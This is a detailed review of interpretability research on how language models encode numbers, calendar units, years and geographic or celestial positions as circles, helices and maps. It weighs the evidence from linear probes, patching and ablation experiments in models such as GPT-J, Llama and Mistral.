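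A linear probe can score at chance even when the embeddings contain the information. A linear probe for a number's remainder on division by 7 failed this way, although the sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues identified nearly every number in Llama 3 1B, and the remainder can be worked out from the number.

### Numbers of two or three tokens

Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which the models' tokenizers split into two or three tokens. They trained probes to predict remainders from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer of seven models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3. Kappa was at least 97.7% for division by 2, 5 and 10, at least 96.3% for 100, and between 88.4% and 99.0% for 1,000. For 7 it was between −1.8% and 2.7%.

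They describe this as a harder test because the model has to carry information forward from earlier tokens. But the last digit alone determines the remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, and the last token always includes that digit. When Llama-3 splits a six-digit number into two chunks of three, the last token also determines the remainders for 100 and 1,000. The high scores therefore show that the remainders are still linearly readable in the middle of the network, but they are weak evidence that the model has combined its tokens. Štefánik and colleagues found better evidence by recovering the preceding chunk of digits from the last token's hidden state.

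A probe may be able to read the remainders of the numbers in a question but not the remainder of the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-1B after further training. Linear probes on the model's hidden states identified the last digits of the two numbers in an addition problem 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A different training method raised the accuracy for the sum to 84.8%.

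### Which earlier conclusions still hold

The theorem weakens conclusions based on spectra alone, such as the suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that periodic features are common in pretrained models. The later probes support that suggestion for GPT-2 XL, but the peaks weren't enough to establish it. Štefánik and colleagues found agreement among the strongest frequencies of eight models, but this evidence is also purely spectral. It shows that the same periods dominate in each model, but not that the residue classes are separable in each.

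The survey of peaks by Fu and colleagues has the same gap. It included GPT-OSS, Llama-4, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, none of which is among the eight models they probed. Testing xLSTM would be especially useful because it extends the LSTM design, which failed in their own training runs.

Results from probes and interventions don't depend on inferring separable classes from peaks. The sinusoidal probes identified numbers absent from their training data, which would be very unlikely if variation within classes obscured the periodic signal. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of a sum from a Llama model's hidden states. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from about layer 15 onward. When both predictions are accurate, sums with the same remainder must lie close to the same point on a circle, at least in the directions the probes use.

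Zhou and colleagues also ran two experiments that don't rely on peaks in the embeddings. In the first, they filtered the short-period waves out of GPT-2 XL's internal outputs, which sharply reduced its accuracy on addition. In the second, they trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random starting weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it fixed, pretrained token embeddings, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings must contain something that helps with addition, although this could be partly information about the numbers' size rather than the waves.

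Weak peaks are also poor evidence that a model lacks separable classes. The embeddings in OLMo 2 32B show little of the wave pattern, but a linear probe could still recover the numbers' remainders if there is a direction along which the numbers vary even less within classes than between them. Fu and colleagues did not probe this model.

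## How pretrained models represent months, years and places

The spelling of "Lima" or "Thursday" doesn't indicate where Lima is or when Thursday comes. A model can only learn this from how people use the words, so similar spelling is less of a problem here than with numbers. Researchers have recovered coordinates or dates from the hidden states of nearly every open model they have tested, and weekdays form rings in several model families. But most of this work examines each model separately, so it is weaker evidence of a shared geometry than the direct comparisons of number vectors.

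### A map of the world in Llama 2

Much of the later research builds on Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2. They compiled six lists with a total of about 187,000 entries. Three were lists of places: around the world, in the United States and in New York City. The others were historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The researchers ran each entry through the model and recorded the hidden state of its last token at every layer. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalizes large weights:

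Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the hidden state for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe could memorize much of its training data, because these hidden states have 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions. The table gives R² on names held out from the probes' training data, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 neurons.

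| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 13B linear | 13B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
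| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The linear probes score higher on larger models for all six datasets. The New York City dataset has the lowest scores, probably because many of its entries are obscure schools and public buildings. Within each model, the scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found the same pattern with much lower scores. They suspect the scores are lower because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two families differ in other ways.

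In the 70B model, the scores were about the same whether the prompt asked for a place's latitude and longitude or contained only its name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. The model therefore seems to retrieve a place's location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, as long as it can recognize the name.

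### Coordinates or lists of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. A model might have a separate direction for each country, with the hidden state for Lyon indicating only that Lyon is in France. A probe could then assign France's average latitude to the French direction, Peru's to the Peruvian direction, and so on. Its predictions would form a good map of the world, but the positions of the countries would come from the probe's training data.

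To test this, they trained probes on data that left out an entire country, then tested them on places in that country. They measured proximity error, the share of all places in the dataset whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures had less effect on predicted dates, raising the error from 0.115 to 0.119.

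The probe usually placed countries missing from its training data in the right direction on the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and they acknowledge that membership in a larger region could also explain it. For example, a probe that has never seen a Swiss town could still place one in Europe if the hidden state marks it as European.

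*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) gives the membership explanation some support. It took the space features from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and rotated them so that each was close to zero for most places. Many of the rotated features then picked out particular US states, while rotated time features separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rotation favours localized features, so it may divide a smooth map into patches. But it couldn't do this to a flat, two-dimensional map, because any weighted sum of latitude and longitude changes steadily across the whole country. The hidden states must therefore contain more than a pair of coordinates.

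Gurnee and Tegmark had similarly conjectured that the model represents a place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales, such as country, region and city. A map made of such memberships would blur the distinction that their test was designed to draw. Ordinary vocabulary could supply much of the information for this map, since *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that even in static word vectors, which do not depend on context, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising".

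### Why a good linear probe does not imply a straight line

Gurnee and Tegmark found that nonlinear probes never raised R² by more than 0.02 over linear ones and often lowered it. They took this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that the information is linearly decodable. The weaker claim means that a weighted sum of a vector's components gives the right value, even if the vectors don't lie along a straight line.

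Suppose that a model places the years 1900 to 1999 at equal intervals around a half circle. A linear probe can estimate each year from how far across the half circle it lies, with an R² of about 0.985. The typical error is three or four years, and the largest errors are at the ends, where the probe predicts about 1909 for 1900. A nonlinear probe could remove these errors, but it would raise R² by only 0.015. The small gains that Gurnee and Tegmark found with nonlinear probes are therefore compatible with a curve as well as a line.

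*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve. It linked each year's vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances from 1900 along these links. Ordering the years by distance gave a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. A second measure, based on how many pairs of years are in the right order, gave 0.97, which means about 98.5% of pairs were correct.

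A full circle is harder to recover with a linear probe. If the months are evenly spaced around a ring, a probe trained to predict their numbers from 1 to 12 gets an R² of only 0.63, because December (12) is next to January (1). Probes for the sine and cosine of each month's angle would fit perfectly, so a probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong target.

Gurnee and Tegmark's high linear probe scores for places also don't establish whether Llama 2 has a flat map or a globe. If a model placed evenly spread locations on a perfect globe, a linear probe would recover latitude with an R² of 0.99 and longitude with 0.56. The longitude score would be higher for real places, since few are near the line in the Pacific where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°.

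### Rings of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles without specifying in advance what to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and examined the shape each group produced. In GPT-2 small, three groups each arranged one set in order around a circle: the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months.

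They picked out these groups by eye, so they could have found circles by chance among many shapeless clouds. To check, they scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on whether their shapes could be broken down into simpler parts. A group scores low if a rotation splits its cloud of points into two independent coordinates, or into parts that are never active together. The three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

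The circles are clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponds to the strength of the signal and changes the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as closer to a cone. They also found circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B when they gave these models calendar problems, such as which month is four months after January. On those prompts, the circle lay in the two largest principal components at many layers. Intervening on the circles affected the models' answers, but GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 weekday problems right even though it also had circles.

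*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also found rings of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. It averaged each model's hidden states for each weekday. In every case checked, the shortest closed route through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. This would be unlikely to happen by chance, because seven points can be joined into a closed loop in 360 ways. The test uses distances in the full hidden state, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a two-dimensional view that happens to show a ring.

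It is less clear whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days and months formed separate clusters with nothing between them. They then found that "very early" moved Mistral's vector for a weekday towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the ring also represented time within the day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the clock times they tested moved the vectors by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vectors by similar amounts. Nearly all the variation due to clock time was perpendicular to the plane of the ring.

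They also looked in ordinary text for positions between the weekdays. In 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, vectors for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, enough to fill much of the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters, so the surrounding text had mostly moved the whole ring rather than moving individual days towards their neighbours.

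Llama's weekdays are therefore better described as seven separate points in a circular order. The claim that the three models share that order still stands, but "ring" here refers to the order and not to a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Their results don't show whether the curves for years or the maps of places also have gaps.

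### Years as numbers and as dates

A year is both a number and a date, and a model's treatment of it depends on which one the prompt asks about. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. They then repeated the test with the word "number" in place of "year". For numbers, the ratings of most models fitted a logarithmic scale. For years, most fitted a scale centred on the present:

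d(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

This version applies when both years are on the same side of the reference year R, which Li and colleagues set at 2025. The scale compresses the distant past, so 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart but 1525 and 1535 are only 0.02 apart. The pattern was clearer in the larger models.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of ten of these models, four from the Llama 3 family and six from Qwen2.5, to predict the distance between the two years in the prompt on either the ordinary logarithmic scale or the one centred on 2025. In the smaller Llama models, the ordinary scale was easier to recover in every layer. In the 8B and 70B Llama models, the two scales were about equally easy to recover by the final layers. In the Qwen models, the ordinary scale emerged first, then became much harder to recover in the last layers, where the scale centred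 on 2025 became easiest to recover.

This is one of the few results that show a consistent difference between model families. Tokenization could be part of the reason, but as with number vectors, Llama and Qwen differ in too many other ways to tell. The probes read the hidden state just before the model gave its rating, so they may reflect how the model prepares an answer rather than how it arranges the years.

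Li and colleagues suggest that the training text contributes to the pattern, because three separate embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector, also placed years in the distant past and future close together. However, embedding models are also trained neural networks, so their agreement doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

### Does longitude join up at the Pacific?

A model that has learned the shape of the Earth should place Tokyo and Los Angeles on neighbouring parts of a loop rather than at opposite ends of a line. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this loop in Google's embedding model text-embedding-004. To get an axis without training a probe, they choose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtract one vector in each pair from the other, and add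 up the differences. They then rank every other item by how closely its vector aligns with that axis.

With only two pairs of places defining each axis, the method gave a correlation of 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude. An axis built from four examples has little capacity to memorize a map, so this result usefully complements those from probes with thousands of weights. The method also put US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in roughly chronological order. But for news articles, an axis built from one period did not extend reliably to earlier or later dates. The researchers concluded that the axis followed changes in the content of the news rather than an abstract scale of time.

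The loop test divided the world's well-known cities into three arcs and checked whether the method ordered the cities within each arc. The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

| Arc, going east | Kendall's τ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The last arc matters most because it crosses the Pacific. If the model placed cities along a straight line by longitude, an axis running east would put Los Angeles before Tokyo. An axis running west would put Tokyo first but reverse the order of the cities on each side of the ocean. Neither axis would order the whole arc correctly, so the high score is some evidence that the model arranges cities in a loop.

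That argument fails if nearly all the cities in the arc are in North America. With one Asian city and 30 American ones, for example, a straight line would put only 30 of the 465 pairs in the wrong order, for a τ of 0.87. Feuerstein and colleagues also scored each arc separately, so the test doesn't show that the three arcs join up into a circle. They say only that the model "may be capturing" the circular nature of longitude, and they plan to test this with a circular projection. Fitting the sine and cosine of longitude for all the cities at once would be more convincing.

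### The night sky as a sphere

The evidence for a closed surface is better for the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 billion to 235 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral Large 2, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b. They used the names of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Crab Nebula. They put each name into 25 prompts about what is nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is".

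At each layer, they reduced the hidden states to a few principal components and fitted a linear regression from these to positions on a sphere. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position from a regression fitted to the rest. In six of the models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers using eight or fewer components, with a median error of 12° to 21°. Random guesses would be 90° off on average.

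This test is easier than leaving out a whole country, because the probe's training data still includes nearby objects. A probe tested on Betelgeuse, for example, has been trained on Orion, the constellation that Betelgeuse belongs to. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so recognizing the right one could be enough to produce errors of about the reported size. But 88 constellations can't each have an independent direction in a space of eight dimensions, and a probe with eight inputs has too few weights to memorize where they all belong. The vectors must therefore already place neighbouring constellations near each other, which makes the membership objection weaker here than for Llama 2.

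The researchers then asked whether a flat star chart would fit just as well. Astronomers specify positions in the sky by declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude. On a flat chart, two stars on the celestial equator with right ascensions of 1° and 359° are at opposite edges, although they are only 2° apart in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore tested how much each coordinate contributed to the squared distances between objects' vectors:

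M = (βₓMₓ + βᵧMᵧ + β_zM_z) + (β_RA M_RA + β_Dec M_Dec) + error

M holds the observed squared distances. Each of the other matrices holds the squared distances along one coordinate, with the sphere's three in the first parentheses and the chart's two in the second. Declination is nearly identical to one of the sphere's coordinates, so the data can't separate those two. But the coefficient for right ascension was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates contributed strongly. This rules out a flat chart, at least in the top eight components.

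The sphere depends on the prompt much more than Llama 2's map of the world did. When the prompts were about an object's age, discovery or temperature instead of its neighbours, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components, though a weak signal remained in the top 32. Researchers who used only general prompts would probably have concluded that these models don't have a map of the sky.

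The exception was gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere was much harder to recover. Putting the prompts into the special conversation format used in its training made the result even worse. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the model directly for coordinates in the sky, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, about as well as the other models that reason before answering. The probes read its hidden states without letting it reason first, so it might compute positions only when a task requires them.

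The other reasoning models also gave coordinates far more accurate than the positions in their spheres, so they probably don't use the spheres to answer. In this respect, gpt-oss-120b resembles OLMo 2 32B, which adds accurately without the usual waves in its embeddings.

### Comparing shapes across families

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models from several families short stories about three people, with a question such as who was the first to take a bus. Each story included a date, time of day, duration, frequency or historical event for each person. For each kind of information, they compared the same seven possible shapes for the models' representations, including a line, a logarithmic line, a half circle, a circle and a set of separate clusters.

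Each shape specifies how far apart any two items should be. For a circle, with the dates of the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is

d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Dates half a year apart are at a distance of 2, the diameter of the circle, while 1 January and 31 December are at almost the same point. On a line, those two dates would be the farthest apart. The method finds the linear projection of the hidden states into three dimensions that best matches these distances, and then measures the mismatch on items left out of the fit:

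S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Here W is the projection, x is a hidden state, and 0 is a perfect match. The shape with the lowest score fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues applied this to models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families, and to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. They report that the best-fitting shapes are stable across families and sizes, and that a similar test on geography also found shapes shared between models. They warn that competing shapes often have close scores, so they used repeated statistical tests to choose between them. They also found that the shape changes with the question, even when the story stays the same, so a fair comparison between two models has to use the same prompts. They tested only Llama at larger sizes, so it's unknown from this study whether the other families would still share its shapes at 70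 billion parameters.

This is better evidence that the models' representations are similar than separate R² scores are, because it compares every model with the same set of alternatives. But the projection can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can turn an oval into a circle. The representations therefore have the same type of shape, but not necessarily the same distances.

Most of the other results show only that researchers can decode times and places from each model separately. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe for every model, as did Berdnikov and Liokumovich. A probe could recover latitude with an R² of 0.9 both from a model that stored a list of countries and from one that stored a smooth map. Štefánik and colleagues directly compared how different models arrange numbers, but none of these studies of months, years and places reports a comparison of that kind. Researchers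 could make one without a probe by ranking the same pairs of cities by similarity in Llama and in Qwen and checking how closely the rankings agree.

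## Whether models compute with these geometries

A linear probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers test for use by changing the geometry while the model works on a problem and checking whether its answer changes. In activation patching, they replace part of a hidden state with the same part from another prompt, or with an artificial version. In ablation, they erase that part, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Both kinds of experiment suggest that some models use circles of period 2, 5 and 10 to add. The circle of months has a smaller role, at least in the one model whose month arithmetic researchers have traced step by step.

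### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models add by rotating positions on the helix, as some small networks trained only on modular addition do. On the circle of period 10, 37 is at 252° and 48 is at 288°. To add them, a model would start at 252° and turn by 288°, ending at 180°, the position of numbers whose last digit is 5. On the circle of period 100, 37 is at 133.2° and 48 is at 172.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85.

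Their first evidence is the patching experiment they used to judge the helix's fit in GPT-J. In a problem such as 12 + 48, they replaced the hidden state for 12 with a helix version of 37 and measured how much the model's score for the answer 85 (37 + 48) rose. The full helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state for 37, and the four circles without the line had 82%, so the line contributes little to addition.

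Patching shows that the helix contains enough information, but GPT-J might normally rely on something else in the hidden state. The researchers therefore erased only the helix's directions, which reduced performance about as much as erasing the entire hidden state. They repeated the patching in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the helix again outperformed principal components and polynomials in most comparisons.

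If the models add by rotation, a helix for the sum should appear at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At some layers of GPT-J, a nine-value helix for the sum restored the correct answer better than 27 principal components did. Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B also had a helix for the sum, but its effect was weaker in Llama. The rotation account therefore fits worst in the most accurate of the three models. Llama gets 98.0% of these sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

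Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the intermediate steps only in GPT-J. Each of its 28 layers has 16 attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token's hidden state separately. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly copy the helices of the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onward turn it into a score for each possible answer.

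GPT-J solved 80% of the problems when the researchers held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average values. They then replaced the inputs to that 1% with values calculated from the line and the four circles. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

The missing piece is the rotation itself. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles, so the model needs something equivalent to

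cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

which involves multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like this one, but they could not isolate the calculation. Their evidence shows that two helices go into the MLPs and a helix for the sum comes out. Some small networks combine circles by a different method, so the same inputs and outputs don't prove that GPT-J rotates anything.

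GPT-J's mistakes suggest that it uses the circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. An answer that is off by 10 still has the right positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain them. The researchers concluded that the model probably errs when turning the helix into an answer.

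### Removing waves and adding them

In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the network use which waves. In a GPT-2 XL with extra training on addition, they filtered either the long-period or the short-period waves out of the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. The model got only 35.9% of sums right without long-period waves in the MLPs, compared with 98.1% without short-period waves there. Removing the long-period waves from the attention layers had almost no effect, but removing them from both parts reduced accuracy to 5.9%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly work out the answer's approximate size, while attention handles the remainders.

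GPT-J splits the computation between MLPs and attention differently from GPT-2 XL. Its MLPs build the circles for the sum, and most of its important attention heads only copy information. The difference could come from GPT-2 XL's extra training, other differences between the models, or differences between the two methods. Both models depend on periodic features, but they probably don't use the same procedure.

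Štefánik and colleagues tried to correct errors by strengthening the wave pattern. They used multiplication and division problems that three models had answered incorrectly. For each whole number from 0 to 999, they created an artificial hidden state that their sinusoidal probe would read as that number. They then blended the one for the correct answer, e, into the model's own hidden state, h:

new hidden state = αh + (1 − α)e

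Here α sets how much of the original remains. With the best layer and α for each case, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. The researchers argue that the precision of the waves helps determine whether a model answers correctly.

But the artificial hidden state also contains the correct answer, so the result shows that later layers can use an answer encoded as waves, but not that blurred waves caused the error. A better test would sharpen the waves for whatever number the hidden state already held. Štefánik and colleagues came closer to this by removing layers that pushed the hidden state away from the probe's wave pattern. This improved accuracy in four of six cases without supplying the answers.

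Building circles into a model tests more directly whether they help with arithmetic. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave each number a single token whose embedding has two dimensions per digit, calculated from Fourier features. A 38-million-parameter Transformer trained from scratch with these embeddings outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and was 100% accurate on more than 100,000 test problems. On addition of six-digit decimals, it reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 as much data as models with ordinary embeddings. Some of this advantage may come from putting the whole number in one token, since the ordinary embeddings used three to six times as many tokens. The result also can't show why pretrained models have circles, since a feature that is useful for arithmetic could have arisen for another reason.

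### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday and month circles of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the hidden state at the word "Monday". They located the circle with a probe on the first five principal components. They then moved the hidden state to the point on the circle that represents another day, such as Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

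They compared moving the point on the circle with inserting the real hidden state for Thursday, or only its first five principal components. In early layers, moving the point had almost the same effect as inserting the entire hidden state, and usually a larger effect than inserting the five components. This was true of both models and both tasks, though the evidence was stronger for weekdays. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

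The probe was fitted using the correct order of the days, so it could have imposed a circle that the model doesn't use. To check this, Engels and colleagues intervened on a plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral without weekday labels. This put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average score of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the probe. The autoencoder's plane worked better than the probe in other layers. Two layers earlier, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

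This is good evidence that both models use the circle to identify which day or month the question is about. Engels and colleagues also called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But their interventions changed the position of the starting day, and a model could use that position to look up the day without moving around the circle. The interventions also stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the end of the prompt.

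### Why Llama turns August into 8

*Arithmetic in the Wild* follows the calculation past that point in Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" To find where the model combines August and six, the researchers searched each layer for a small set of directions that they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. They could change the month or the number separately just before the MLP in layer 18, and could change the answer after it.

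If a model rotated along the month circle, that circle should be present at the end of the prompt in layer 18. The researchers could reliably find a circle there only from layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs. The circle was present throughout at the word "August".

They then transferred the hidden state for the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. Over 60% of such transfers produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100. The extra 100 is consistent with a circular representation, since 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. The transferred states also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, even though both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

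The transfer worked in the other direction too. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February. For all three calendar tasks, transfers from addition gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is.

Many of Llama's wrong answers came after it had added correctly. For "twenty months after October", the model gave the wrong month, but transferring its hidden state into an addition problem could reveal the sum, 30. Among transfers from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, 63% revealed the correct sum.

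The addition depends on only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the corresponding circle. The researchers either set these neurons to zero or kept them and set all the others in that MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
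|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

*Llama-3.1-8B, for offsets of up to one year, one week or one day, and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.*

These neurons could also do the multiplication that rotation requires. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point mainly from one sum and the offset mainly from the other. In ordinary addition, however, both sums respond to both numbers, so this explanation may not apply.

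The researchers also steered the calendar answers along circles they had found from ordinary addition alone. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than usual, and steering largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Llama may therefore also rely on information outside these circles.

The results for weekdays were less consistent than those for months. In transfers between tasks, the sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings are more compatible than they look, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which has the same position as 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The researchers used only those circles to steer weekdays. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, but they are confident it uses the addition neurons.

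### What the month circle is for

These findings are evidence against the idea that the month circle exists for month arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B has the circle, but it seems to turn the month into a number, add in base ten, and turn the sum back into a month. If it added on the circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But the model got every month question right when the answer came before the end of the year, and only 55.0% right when the count had to pass December.

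GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it failed most of the weekday questions and got only 10 of the 144 month questions right. Success at this kind of arithmetic therefore can't be the reason it has the circles.

The month circle could still help with other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested only questions that count forward, so it can't rule out that Llama uses the circle to count backward or to judge how far apart two months are. It also did not examine how the model turns 14 into February. The circle reappears in later layers, so it could play a role in that step.

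A task explanation is better supported for the number circles, because models do use them to add. But a model could have learned the circles from the way numbers occur in text and only later started using them for arithmetic. None of these interventions can rule that out, because they were all done on models that had finished training.

### Counting characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word would run past the margin. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, so to predict the line break it has to work out how long the current line is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much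 as "place cells" in animals' brains respond to different locations.

Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The model arranges these estimates at right angles, so a single straight cut separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. The researchers supported this account with interventions. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting. Unlike the month circle, this geometry is directly involved in the calculation.

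*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that the exact shape matters less. Erasing the directions of a character-count helix had little effect at ordinary line widths but increased errors on wider lines. In a separate test, a version of a model trained on line breaking missed the correct position by an average of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for a version trained to match an ideal helix. Yet the line-breaking version's hidden states fitted the helix less well across counts from 20 to 300, with an R² of 0.19 against 0.34.

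### Coordinates that may not affect the answer

The evidence that models use these geometries is weakest for places. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that their probes did not directly show that Llama 2 uses its map of the world, so they looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probes. The activity of these neurons followed the true locations or dates for every kind of name in the datasets. This shows that the network itself has components sensitive to those directions, which the researchers could then ablate. But a neuron's activity can follow latitude without affecting the model's answers about geography.

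*More than Correlation* (2023) edited the map directly by moving a city's hidden state towards or away from the city's true coordinates, and compared the effect with that of random changes. It measured the effect with a separate classifier, trained on the model's last layer to predict the city's country. If the researchers gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, for example, they expected the classifier to predict Argentina. Such a change would show that location information reaches the last layer, but not that the model's own output changes.

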